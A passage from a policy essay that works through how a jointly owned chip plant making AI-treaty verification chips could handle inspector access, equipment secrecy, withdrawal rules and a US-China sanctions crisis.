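Inspectors at a jointly owned chip plant couldn't tell whether a finished chip had been tampered with without destroying it, so they would have to know what each machine did to the wafer. If an American company supplied a machine that was sealed to protect its trade secrets, the seal could also hide sabotage. The machine's software might print a few transistors differently on selected chips, while Chinese inspectors saw a normal production run.

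Maintenance makes sealing even less practical. Centrifuges need no maintenance once they are running, but engineers regularly open chipmaking machines to clean and adjust them and replace parts. If the maker's staff opened a black box every week with nobody watching, it would be the easiest place in the plant to tamper.

The example therefore uses neither Urenco's arrangement nor ITER's protection for suppliers' secrets, and allows no security exception like CERN's. It has three levels of access:

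| What | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Chip design and test results | Everyone |
| Machine settings, software and production records | Inspectors from both rivals |
| Insides of machines that can change a chip | A few inspectors from each rival, who must keep what they see confidential |

Machines that cannot alter a circuit, such as water pumps, could stay sealed if inspectors had checked their connections to the rest of the plant.

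Publishing the design would probably be the easiest part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that open-source processors exist but are far slower than the best AI hardware. But a chip that measures electricity use doesn't need to be fast. The paper also says both sides might need years of joint work before they trusted a shared facility's hardware and software.

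Equipment makers might refuse to sell on these terms. The plant would spend €7 billion on machines once, while the makers' largest customers buy new ones every year, and a stolen design could cost a maker far more than it earned from the sale. Makers would be less likely to refuse to sell older models, because the secrets in them are worth less. If a maker still refused, the plant would have to find another supplier or do without that machine.

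### Leaving the plant

The example borrows ITER's ban on withdrawal during the treaty's first ten years. A member that left later would have to give two years' notice, pay its share of the closing costs and keep the plant's secrets. Similarly, under the 2011 centrifuge agreement, the duties to protect technology and use it peacefully continue after the agreement ends.

The Treaty of Cardiff is a better model for renewal than ITER's treaty because extending it doesn't require a unanimous vote. It lasts 30 years and then renews automatically for ten years at a time, unless one of the governments gives a year's notice of withdrawal.

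A ban on leaving could deter governments from joining. If the AI agreement collapsed in the treaty's sixth year, the United States would still have to pay €300 million a year for a plant it shared with China and no longer needed. Members should therefore be free to leave if the AI agreement ends, or if the panel of engineers confirms that another member has tampered with the chips. In the second case, the other members could also suspend that member's voting rights and its access to sensitive rooms, without expelling it.

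A ban on withdrawal would do little to stop a government that had decided to leave. Its main benefit would be that a country that stopped cooperating would still be a member, so it could return later without asking its rival to readmit it.

### A rupture in the fifth year

Suppose that in the plant's fifth year of production, the United States accuses China of a large cyberattack and bans Americans from dealing with Chinese state bodies. This is the treaty's ninth year, so neither country can withdraw yet. All members' sanctions laws exempt the plant's money, goods, transport, software and people. The plant has a six-month store of spare parts and a two-year stock of chips.

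Much depends on whether Washington respects its own exemption.

| | If the exemption holds | If the United States overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | Deliveries continue, some of them late | American parts stop |
| Visas | The host admits both sides' inspectors | The host still admits them, but the Americans go home |
| Payments | Both rivals pay | The American contribution stops |
| Software support | Updates and repair visits continue | The plant keeps its existing software but gets no new fixes |
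| Votes | Both rivals keep theirs, and the old budget carries over | The same |
| Making trusted chips | Continues | Stops immediately |

Even if the exemption holds, the first months would be difficult, because a treaty can't easily make companies willing to deal with the plant. Shipping companies and banks might refuse lawful business, as they did with Russia in 2022, because a mistake could cost them more than they would earn from the plant.

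The plant would need only about 4,200 of the 40,000 wafers it could make each month, so when the store of parts ran out, engineers could take parts from idle machines. Inspectors from both sides would have to watch them do it. This would not work if the plant had only one machine of a certain kind, so the members should buy at least two of each.

Payments could also continue for some time if no bank would transfer China's €300 million. China could pay the money into a blocked account, and the treaty would count this as payment, so China would keep its votes. The organisation would draw on its reserve until it could use the money in the account.

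The plant would keep approved copies of every program and block the machines' makers from connecting remotely, so nobody could switch the machines off from outside. Software would then be a problem only when a new fault appeared, because fixing it might need an engineer from the company that built the machine. Companies can withdraw these engineers quickly. In October 2022, the United States barred its citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American toolmakers withdrew staff from some Chinese plants within days.

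The Council could do little during the crisis except keep the plant running. Neither rival would likely approve a new chip design or a new Director-General. This would be tolerable for a year or two, unless someone found a flaw in the existing design.

If Washington overrode the exemption, the departure of its 75 inspectors would do the most damage. The plant should stop production, because the United States would not trust chips made without them. Before the Americans left, the sensitive rooms should be locked with both sides' seals, and the cameras should keep running. Trust would be easier to restore if the plant had stood idle under seal than if it had run for a year with only Chinese inspectors.

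If the plant closed, the AI agreement would not fail immediately. Verification chips already in data centres would keep working, and the stock would supply new ones for two years if the host and the second country released them to both sides. After that, if the agreement required a verification chip beside every new AI chip, neither rival could expand its data centres without breaking it. The shortage would give both governments a reason to reopen the plant, but also a reason to abandon the agreement.

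No treaty could prevent some of these stoppages. A government can order its citizens home, and its legislature can override the exemption. A company can stop supplying the plant. A country outside the treaty can refuse an export licence, perhaps under pressure from one of the rivals. Either rival can announce that it no longer trusts the chips, whatever the inspectors have found.

If the Americans came back after a year, both sides would first check the seals and recordings together. They would then inspect the machines, make a trial batch and take some of the chips apart. Idle machines also need adjusting before they make good chips again, so even a friendly restart would probably take months.
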